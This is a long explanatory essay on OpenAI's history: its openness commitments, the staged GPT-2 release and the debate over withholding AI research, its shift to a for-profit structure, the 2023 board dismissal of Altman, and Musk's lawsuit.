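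OpenAI's statements to the IRS are the better evidence for a broken promise, because in them it described free research and open-source software as central to its mission and said it had no plans for commercial products. Some accounts overstate the case. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* says OpenAI committed itself to open source in its charter, but the Charter contains no such commitment and the certificate contains only a hedged one.

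OpenAI replies that it never promised to open-source AGI and that Musk knew this, and OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's email and Musk's "Yup" as proof. The reply is convincing for AGI itself, because the founders had expected since June 2015 to hold some work back. It is less convincing for GPT-3, which was far from AGI as the Charter defines it. In the body of its post, OpenAI also began the quotation after Sutskever's sentence about a hard takeoff and ended it before his remark about recruitment. The quoted passage therefore shows that the founders agreed to become less open, but not that danger was a reason.

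Musk drew this distinction himself long before the trial. Two days after OpenAI announced Microsoft's exclusive licence, he posted that it seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI, Local News Matters recounts. That is consistent with his "Yup", because selling one company exclusive rights helps keep a model from someone unscrupulous only if the buyer is more careful than everyone else.

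OpenAI can say that it kept the promise Sutskever thought it had made, to share the fruits of AI. Its lawyers pointed out in 2025 that more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT, which has a free version, and Altman wrote in 2026 that the goal was to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". This is a very large benefit, but users have it on OpenAI's terms, and in 2015 the founders had worried about who would control the technology as well as who could use it.

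The founders may instead have said one thing in public and meant another, which is the explanation the documents best support for 2016. While Musk and Altman praised open-sourcing in interviews, Sutskever told them by email that full sharing was a temporary strategy that helped with hiring. Later that year, OpenAI told the IRS that sharing was central to its mission. This fell short of outright deceit, since the launch statement was careful, Brockman was ready to give *Wired* the main caveat, and the Charter made that caveat public in April 2018. A researcher who took a large pay cut in early 2016 to work in the open had more reason to feel misled than Musk, who had read Sutskever's email and agreed with it.

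## When should a laboratory withhold a result or a model?

OpenAI warned in its Charter that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. Ten months later, on 14 February 2019, it acted on that warning when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of coherent prose, but declined to release it. Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy work, were among those who wrote the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

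### GPT-2

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. OpenAI published a paper, a much smaller version and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

OpenAI initially withheld the full GPT-2 model because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. People already did all of this, but GPT-2 might let them do it far more cheaply. OpenAI admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit who did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

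In May OpenAI settled on a staged release, which had four steps in all:

| Month (2019) | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI did alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Published the paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Shared larger versions with selected partners and published samples of the models' output |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Published a report on the experiment and a model agreement for sharing unreleased systems |
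| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Published a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

The final release came on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

Between releases, OpenAI watched for misuse and asked universities to test the models. Researchers at Cornell found that 72 per cent of one group of readers thought GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the New York Times, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. In August, OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version and wrote in the same post that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

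Researchers at Cornell later asked people to score the credibility of text written by three versions of GPT-2 out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model got 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI gave the small difference between the 774-million model and the full model as a reason to release the full one. By the same measure, releasing the 774-million model in August had been the riskier step, because it raised the score by 0.65, compared with 0.19 for the full model.

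OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to anarchism, showing that extremists could do the same. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on the detector alone. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and the detector is wrong about 5 per cent of both kinds. It would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so about five in every six flags would be false.

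By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". It had found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code and no actual cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the public had only the smaller versions for most of those nine months, and competent propagandists would not have disclosed that they were using them. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

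### Could others build it anyway?

Delaying GPT-2's release could help only until other people trained an equivalent model. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that training one in a month would take about $50,000 of rented computing, or perhaps twice that after mistakes. He thought someone willing to wait ten months could buy the hardware and do it for about $20,000.

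Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind such models, expected the decision to gain at least a couple of months, and he welcomed the extra time. But he thought the most likely serious misuser was a foreign government running a disinformation campaign, which could easily find $100,000, while the small organisations that might want to study the model or defend themselves against it could not. He did not know whether OpenAI should release it.

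In June Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, announced that he had trained a copy of the full GPT-2 model. He then discovered, with OpenAI's help, that it was much worse than the original. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.63 and his copy 109.47 (lower is better). In *Addendum* he explained that he had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI but had got details of the training wrong. He decided not to release the copy, partly because somebody might use it as a shortcut to a better one.

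In August, shortly after OpenAI's third GPT-2 release, two master's students at Brown University published the weights of a full-size copy that performed about as well as the original on most tests. Neither had worked on language models before. Google supplied the computing, which Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued in *OpenGPT-2* at about $50,000, as Howard had predicted. By then OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 privately.

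OpenAI kept a full-size GPT-2 model from the general public for about six months, and from well-equipped laboratories for less time. By 2024 anyone could train a model of that class for around $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024).

### Publicity or practice?

Many academics thought OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 to get attention. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, accused it of using danger as clickbait. Zachary Lipton was more moderate in an essay that Zeus News reproduces. He thought OpenAI's staff might well be worried, and he had considered such technology risky since 2015. But he considered GPT-2 good, ordinary work that any of dozens of groups might have produced within a month or two, so he did not see what withholding it achieved.

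OpenAI planned the coverage by briefing selected journalists in advance on condition that they all publish at the same time, which The Next Web described as normal practice. This planning does not settle whether the fear was sincere, because OpenAI also wanted a public debate, which required publicity.

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that OpenAI's secrecy harmed science because other researchers have to be able to check extraordinary results. He thought people would believe OpenAI because of its earlier open work, but if other laboratories copied its secrecy, nobody could tell the honest ones from the dishonest ones.

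Zhang separated destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones. Knowing about a virus does not protect anyone from it, but people who know about Photoshop are harder to fool with a doctored photograph, so he wanted the public to learn what GPT-2 could do. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, pointed out that fakes had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

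Clark defended the decision as a precedent, an argument that did not require GPT-2 to be very dangerous. He told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that if researchers ever built AGI, they would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release had done little good because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate, but that it might still set a useful precedent.

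Others did follow it. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the largest versions of Grover, their fake-news generator, for several months, and the start-up Hugging Face decided not to release one of its large models. But practising on a fairly harmless model is risky, because people who see one warning come to nothing may ignore the next. Willison quotes Clark, who in 2024 compared the decision to a financial bet, in which a person can be right about the future but wrong about the timing.

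Later attempts showed that a staged release also needs good security. Solaiman recounts that in 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the company's servers before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked the weights after 12 days.

### Who gains from a publication?

Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested that reasonable researchers disagreed in this dispute mostly because of different beliefs, rather than different basic values, about how serious the risks of releasing and withholding are, whether withholding works, and whether much more dangerous systems will come soon. Lipton accepted that there was a risk but doubted that withholding would work. Clark defended withholding mainly by pointing to what future systems would need, so his argument could hold even if Lipton was right.

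They also thought that asking only whether to publish left out most of the options, because a laboratory can also choose what to release, when, and to whom. A laboratory that makes these decisions alone can use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep valuable work to itself, so they wanted established procedures and institutions that outsiders would regard as legitimate. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed one such institution, a neutral board that would choose who gets early access. OpenAI had picked its own partners, and an auditor who depends on a company for access may hesitate to publish results that embarrass it.

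In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) took up the narrower question of whether publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. Both sides in the GPT-2 debate had borrowed their ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its approach "responsible disclosure", which in that field means warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics replied that attackers would find out anyway and that defenders need to study the attack.

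Disclosing a flaw works well for software because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and the internet delivers it to millions of machines. Many weaknesses that people can exploit with AI have no patch. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, which works because people recognise one another by voice, a habit they can't change quickly. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only full remedy was to give up master keys.

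Shevlane and Dafoe argued that publication matters most to attackers in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, because the best-resourced attackers may discover the knowledge themselves and the least able cannot use it. Which attackers fall in this zone depends on what the laboratory publishes. A new idea helps skilled groups that had not thought of it, code helps people who could not write it, and weights help people who cannot pay for training.

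OpenAI had published the idea behind GPT-2 but withheld the weights. Withholding them hindered people who lacked the $50,000 to reproduce the model, but did little to stop the governments that worried Howard.

Researchers often justify publishing by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected that reason and advised researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The advice makes sense if researchers can coordinate, but a laboratory that follows it alone may give up the credit without preventing any harm.

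Shevlane and Dafoe also doubted that detectors would be enough to justify openness. When Grover's makers used their detector to filter Grover's articles, the articles that got through were harder to detect, so an attacker who has the detector can use it to improve his fakes. The defenders would often be large companies such as Facebook, which might make the same discoveries without publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security. They did not count the other benefits of open science, so a paper could still be worth publishing even if it made misuse worse.

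### A survey from the autumn of 2019

Between the third and fourth releases of GPT-2, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked researchers for their views on publishing (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). The survey went to 3,030 people with papers at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 answered at least part of it.

One survey question was whether research institutions should practise pre-publication review, meaning a strong norm or policy of seriously discussing the ethics of publishing a piece of work. Twenty per cent of respondents strongly agreed and 39 per cent somewhat agreed.

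Another survey question asked how openly researchers should share different parts of their work, with answers ranging from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". Eighty-four per cent chose the strictest answer for a high-level description of the methods, but only 22 per cent did for the trained model. On average, respondents thought researchers should be encouraged but not required to share code, data and models. Academics and industry researchers did not differ significantly in their answers.

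By that standard, OpenAI had broken no general rule by withholding GPT-2's weights, and the anger online came from people with stronger views than most of their colleagues. But researchers who agree to discuss the ethics of a paper may not agree to suppress it. The 17 per cent who responded to the survey were also more likely to be academics than those who did not. The figures are from 2019, before most of these researchers had seen a model that many people would pay to use.

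### From hiding the model to hiding the method

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 only through hosted access. That July, a group of volunteers including Leahy founded EleutherAI to build a public equivalent, so that the dangers of such models would not stay hidden inside companies. Phang and colleagues accept that some research should not be public, and say the group considers the risks before each major release. EleutherAI's largest model had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. Rising costs had made withholding a model far more effective than it had been in 2019.

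OpenAI's 98-page report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, gives no details of the model's architecture, size, hardware, training data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". In 2019, by contrast, OpenAI had disclosed GPT-2's size and the source of its data, and had given only safety reasons for what it withheld. Schmidt (2023), in *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, objected especially to the silence about GPT-4's training data. Without that information, outsiders cannot easily check whose work the model learned from or what biases it absorbed.

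Sutskever told The Verge that week that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its work so openly, because AI would become too powerful to give away. He said competition was a more important reason for the secrecy than safety at the time, though he expected that to change. His admission is somewhat at odds with his January 2016 email, in which he already expected OpenAI to become less open.

The competitive and safety reasons for withholding can coincide, since on Nick Bostrom's argument a careful laboratory that protects its lead also gains time for safety. But every laboratory can believe it is the careful one. A laboratory's claim to be careful would be more convincing if it showed its methods to people who were not competitors, such as independent auditors. OpenAI committed to independent auditing in the report.

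Competition can also be a reason to publish. In an October 2022 email that Willison (2026) quotes, Sam Altman proposed to OpenAI's board that the company release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. He argued that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. He did not mention safety in the quoted passage.

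Google's publication policy has moved in the same direction as OpenAI's. In 2019, as Whittlestone and Ovadya noted, Google promised to weigh the benefits of its research against the harm from potential abuse before sharing it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the company was most reluctant to publish ideas that competitors could use or results that made Gemini look bad. One current researcher could not imagine it publishing the transformer today, a design that Google researchers described in 2017 and OpenAI used to build GPT-2.

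DeepMind replied that its new rules preserved its teams' ability to publish and contribute to the wider field. A person close to the company said the rules spared researchers from working on papers that it would later block for strategic or competitive reasons. In defending the procedure this way, the person conceded that the motive was at least partly commercial.

### Claude Mythos Preview

By 2026, Amodei and Clark, who had both worked on the GPT-2 announcement, were at Anthropic. That April, the company decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. It cited safety, because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their own software.

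This was responsible disclosure in computer security, the field where the practice began. In 2019 OpenAI could warn people about machine-written text but could not restore their trust in what they read. Software makers can fix their programs, so a head start for defenders is more useful in security, provided that they use it to write patches and customers install them.

The general public waited about two months, until 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic could redirect requests this way because it runs the model on its own servers.

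As with GPT-2, some people suspected that the claims of danger were partly advertising. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence that month in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It concluded that Mythos was much better at exploiting software flaws and had reached that level about seven months sooner than the earlier trend implied. It was less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. Better exploitation alone helps an attacker who already knows of a flaw, but a defender has to find the flaw before anyone can fix it.

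## Did OpenAI have to become a profit-making company?

The cost of training a leading model makes it easier for a company to keep the model to itself, but it also means that most charities cannot afford to train one. OpenAI began as a charity. At the 2026 trial, Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money needed to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

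His defence rests on four premises:

1. Building AGI takes vast computing power.
2. Donors will not give enough to pay for it.
3. Investors will pay, if they can expect a return.
4. A nonprofit that controls the company can still hold it to its mission.

Figures are available to test the claims about money. The claim about nonprofit control is harder to test, but OpenAI's board tried to use that control in November 2023. All four premises also depend on the assumption that OpenAI had to be among the first to build AGI.

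### The cost of keeping up with Google

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), though Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) puts his donations at more than $44 million. Either sum was substantial for a lab whose founders then believed, as Sutskever did in February 2016, that good ideas mattered more than large computer clusters.

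By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind. Researchers had learned to run a single experiment on hundreds of processors, and he told Musk by email that the smallest cluster that could compete was now 10 to 100 times larger than before. OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2 and needed ten times as many GPUs (the chips used to train neural networks) within two months. These emails come from *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a selection that OpenAI (2024) published to defend itself.

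In July Sutskever proposed that OpenAI go from 600 GPUs to 5,000. Buying them would cost up to $12 million, and running them would cost $5 million to $6 million over the next year. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs. He expected OpenAI's spending on hardware to grow exponentially, and thought that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

Musk's $38 million would have covered about two years of spending at the rate Sutskever proposed for the first year, but it was less than half of one per cent of $10 billion. Even the $1 billion that the founders announced at OpenAI's launch was only a tenth of that.

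The estimate now looks low. OpenAI is on course to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and expects about $35 billion in revenue that year, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information. OpenAI also has to run ChatGPT for its customers, an expense that a laboratory selling nothing would avoid, so the $45 billion is not the cost of AGI. But a quarter of that cash would still exceed Sutskever's estimate for all the hardware.

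The evidence about donors is weaker. In January 2018 Brockman reported to Musk that the people he had approached had an appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. That shows they were keener to invest than to donate, but not that OpenAI had reached the limit of what donors would give. OpenAI was also not about to run out of money. In December 2018, three months before it announced that it would take investment, Altman wrote that it should have enough for about two years "even with aggressive growth".

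OpenAI could not keep pace with Google on donations alone. Sutskever wanted an "overwhelming hardware advantage", and expected the hardware for deep learning to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. If he was right, a laboratory willing to wait could have run the same experiments later for a tiny fraction of the cost. The founders would not wait because they feared what DeepMind would do if it built AGI first. The figures are therefore good evidence that a laboratory racing Google needed investors, but much weaker evidence that a charity needed them simply to work on AGI.

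Investors did put money into OpenAI. The University of Western Australia puts Microsoft's investment at $1 billion initially and more than $13 billion over time, which is more than Sutskever's estimate for the whole project. In 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest another $50 billion, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows Microsoft.

### The 2017 negotiations

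Musk had doubts about the nonprofit form before OpenAI launched. In November 2015 he told Altman it would probably be better to have an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. According to Brockman's account of a meeting in July 2017, Musk said a nonprofit had definitely been right early on but might not be right any more. Brockman and Sutskever agreed.

A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that China would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed, and that this was "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman answered with a three-stage plan: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company making AI and hardware from 2018, and then a government project at a date he left open ("when: ??").

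On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at the one-on-one version of Dota 2. Musk called the win "the triggering event", and the founders spent the next six weeks negotiating over a profit-making company.

Musk wanted to be its chief executive. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, reported that he sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60 per cent. He also wanted to appoint four directors, against three seats for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. OpenAI's commentary quotes his statement that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but leaves out the rest of the sentence, where he said this would change quickly. He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 members. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level.

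Another of Musk's rules could have stopped his control from fading. All but one of the existing directors would have to agree to add or remove a director. On a board of seven, each new director would therefore need six votes, including at least three from the four directors Musk chose. If those four were loyal to him, he could have kept his majority for as long as he liked. Musk thought the vote count would hardly ever matter, because in his experience sensible directors rarely fought to a decisive vote.

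Musk had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., on 15 September. Five days later Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He said the pair had been about to make their final commitment when they realised it was a mistake. They were willing to give up equity and make themselves "easily firable" to keep working with Musk, he wrote, but the structure gave Musk "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email from the court record.

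Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI. They pointed out that he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he had said he hated the job. He had also argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to build AGI, it would matter more than any individual who left.

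In the email, Sutskever and Brockman also questioned Altman's motives. They did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons had changed, and they asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had driven their own decisions, and that this was why they had not pressed harder about control. This is an unusually candid statement of what critics of commercial AI laboratories fear, and they made it before earning anything from the company they were discussing.

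Musk replied the same day that he had had enough, and that they could either do something on their own "or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for them to create a start-up. Altman answered the next morning: "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

Both sides have since used this exchange. It supports OpenAI's point that Musk had no objection in principle to a for-profit company, as long as he controlled it. It also supports Musk's point that he was asked for more money as a donor to a nonprofit, and that Altman encouraged him to see it that way. Nobody in these emails promised that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit for ever.

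### Tesla, and Musk's departure

Musk then proposed making OpenAI part of Tesla, his car company. By OpenAI's account, he offered a budget of $1 billion straight away, rising exponentially. OpenAI's staff did not want to work there. In their September email, Sutskever and Brockman had already worried about using Tesla to buy Cerebras, a chip start-up, because Tesla had a duty to maximise its shareholders' returns. The same worry applies to most companies with shareholders, including the kind they had just been negotiating to set up.

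On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He could see only two remedies: a major expansion of OpenAI, funded by far more donations, and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work. He refused to support a public sale of digital tokens, which the founders had considered, because he thought it would make them lose their credibility. Brockman still hoped OpenAI could avoid becoming a business. He called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool, and said that to keep it they should try their best "to remain a non-profit", because their fiduciary duty should be to humanity.

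Musk left the board in February. According to OpenAI, he told staff at a farewell meeting that they should pursue the path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year, and that he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. In December he wrote that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of mattering beside Google was "0%. Not 1%". He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

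Musk agreed with his former colleagues about the cost. He never explained how a nonprofit could have raised billions a year from donors, and he proposed funding OpenAI through Tesla instead. But he did not concede in these emails that OpenAI could take investors' money and still keep its mission.

### How the capped-profit company worked

OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in March 2019. It showed Musk the announcement beforehand, and he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm.

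Under the 100-fold cap, profits on a first-round investment of $10 million would have been divided like this:

| Investor's share of profits without a cap | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

TechCrunch reported at the time that some people thought the change might leave OpenAI no different from other AI start-ups. That was a reasonable worry, because hardly any investment returns a hundred times its cost, and below that level the cap does nothing. In hindsight, the cap looks more meaningful. If the first investors had bought in when OpenAI was worth $3 billion, and their stakes had not been diluted, they would have reached the cap when it was worth $300 billion. OpenAI's valuation has since passed $850 billion.

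The hundredfold cap applied only to that first round, which included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures but not Microsoft, according to Fortune. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor separately. Altman said in 2021 that they were in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a note written to correct the common belief that every investor could earn a hundredfold return. By 2023, OpenAI had changed its rules so that the original cap would rise over time.

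A cap limits what investors can take out of a company but doesn't determine what the company builds, so OpenAI relied on its nonprofit board for that. Only a minority of the directors could hold financial stakes in the company at any one time. When investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including over payouts, only directors without a stake could vote. Altman told Musk in a 2022 text message that the structure also let the board cancel everyone's equity if safety required it.

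These powers were strong on paper. A director with no shares could vote to make every investor's holding worthless, and no investor could outvote her.

### Microsoft and the AGI clause

As another safeguard, Microsoft's 2019 deal with OpenAI covered only technology short of AGI. OpenAI could cite this limit when people asked how a laboratory founded to keep AGI out of one company's hands could sign such a deal.

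Under this safeguard, OpenAI would gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft by denying it, so an important scientific judgement also became a business dispute. The two companies softened the clause in October 2025, but stated on 27 February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. Willison noticed that their next agreement, two months later, in effect ended the clause by having OpenAI continue to share revenue with Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

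OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* sets out the new terms. Microsoft's licence, which still runs to 2032, is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider, though they will normally appear first on Microsoft's. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to an undisclosed total. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the rate as 20 per cent.

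This both adds to the founders' original worry and eases it. If OpenAI builds AGI before 2033, Microsoft will have a licence to it, which the 2019 deal was supposed to prevent. But other companies can have one too, and OpenAI depends less on a single partner than it did.

### November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. Disagreements about safety and the pace of commercialisation underlay the directors' doubts about his candour.

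Much of the evidence came from Sutskever, a director and the chief scientist. He testified in 2026 that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he compiled a document, which he had earlier said was 52 pages long, on what he called a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He confirmed that Altman had undermined executives and set them against one another. He said such conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including creating safe AGI.

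The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned its decision, but he was chief executive again within five days. Brockman resigned the day Altman was dismissed. Microsoft drew up plans to take Altman, Brockman and other employees into a new subsidiary, and staff and investors pressed for Altman's return. The remaining directors talked to Anthropic about merging the two companies under Anthropic's leadership, though Sutskever said the idea did not excite him. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had removed Altman, lost their seats.

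Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said Microsoft had tried to stabilise OpenAI while preparing to hire its staff if necessary (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Musk's lawyer said Nadella had been instrumental in bringing Altman back and choosing the new board. Microsoft did not need to demand anything, though, because once it was ready to employ everyone who left, the directors risked running a laboratory with no researchers.

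This may not have been a fair test of nonprofit control. The board was judging a chief executive's honesty, not stopping a dangerous product, and more of the staff might have supported it if it had shown them its evidence. Sutskever called the dismissal a "Hail Mary", meaning a last, desperate attempt. He soon regretted his part in it and voted to reinstate Altman. He told the court that he hadn't wanted OpenAI to be destroyed.

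Still, a board would face much the same difficulty if it tried to halt a profitable model. OpenAI's employees shared in its profits, so they stood to lose money if the directors slowed the company down. Microsoft could offer them money and computers. In 2017 Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that their greatest power was the ability to leave, and they had not believed him. In 2023 employees threatened to leave, and the board gave way in less than a week despite its legal authority. An independent DeepMind would have faced a similar risk from Google.

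After the nonprofit's one serious attempt to use its control, investors told Altman, according to Fortune, that they did not want to be in a position again where its board could jeopardise their investment. The attempt thus became a reason to weaken the nonprofit's control.

### Who has what power since October 2025

OpenAI negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware for nearly a year before completing its reorganisation in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became a public benefit corporation in which investors hold ordinary shares instead of rights to capped returns.

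| Holder | Share in October 2025 | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | Appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
| Microsoft | 27% | Licence to models and products through 2032; share of revenue until 2030 |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | Profits from their shares; can leave, or decline to invest again |

New investment has since reduced the Foundation's holding to about 22.5 per cent, without affecting its control of the board.

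The Foundation gave up its claim to all profits above the investors' caps in exchange for a fixed share of the whole company. If investors had put in a total of $10 billion, each with a cap of ten times their investment, they would have received the first $100 billion of distributed profits under the old structure and the Foundation would have received the rest. Under the new structure, the Foundation receives 26 per cent of distributed profits from the first dollar.

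- If profits reach $100 billion, the nonprofit gets nothing under the old form and $26 billion under the new one.
- If they reach $1 trillion, it gets $900 billion under the old form and $260 billion under the new one.

The two forms pay the nonprofit equally at about $135 billion. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any cap. Under the new form, the Foundation is better off if OpenAI does moderately well and much worse off if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders thought AGI would make it, which is the outcome the cap was designed for.

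OpenAI can reply that the Foundation is now rich enough to do a great deal of good. At the $852 billion valuation, its 22.5 per cent stake is worth about $190 billion, nearly twice the $97.4 billion that Musk offered for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025. OpenAI rejected that offer.

The Foundation's money does not guarantee it control in practice, however. In a University of Western Australia article, the law scholars Ian Murray and Alexandra Andhov accept that the Foundation formally controls the company, but they describe OpenAI in practice as "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder". The Foundation's power to replace the directors is essentially the power that failed in 2023, and most of the people who would now use it also sit on the company's board. The new structure does not make it harder for staff to leave or for investors to stop funding the company.

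### What Musk asked the court to do

Musk filed his federal lawsuit in 2024. His main claim was that his donations had created a charitable trust, a legal obligation to use the money for a particular charitable purpose, and that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had broken it. He also argued that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break the trust.

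In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the reorganisation while the case was pending. According to Law360, she called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a trust. She found the emails between him and Altman "highly suggestive" but not enough by themselves to show he would probably win.

Just before the trial, Musk dropped his fraud claims. Only two of the 26 claims in his complaint went forward, according to Investor.bg's *Мъск оттегли част от обвиненията си срещу OpenAI* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. He wanted up to $134 billion, all of it for OpenAI's charitable arm. He also asked the judge to turn OpenAI back into a nonprofit and to remove Altman and Brockman.

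Two days before the trial began, Musk messaged Brockman to see whether OpenAI would settle. Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims. Musk replied that by the end of the week he and Altman would be "the most hated men in America", according to an OpenAI court filing described in *Musk wanted to settle with OpenAI just days before their courtroom showdown* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI wanted the jury to see the messages as evidence that Musk was attacking a competitor. The judge refused because OpenAI should have introduced them while Musk was testifying. The messages were relevant to Musk's motives, but even if those were bad, he could still be right that OpenAI broke its obligations as a charity.

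### The testimony

Musk told the jury that the case was simple: "it's not OK to steal a charity." He said he could have founded OpenAI as a for-profit company, like his others, but chose not to. He admitted knowing about early discussions of a for-profit structure, but said Altman had reassured him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. His lawyers showed messages from 2022, sent after reports that Microsoft might invest more at a valuation of $20 billion. Musk told Altman that this felt like a "bait and switch". Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad", then pointed out that Musk had turned down an offer of equity.

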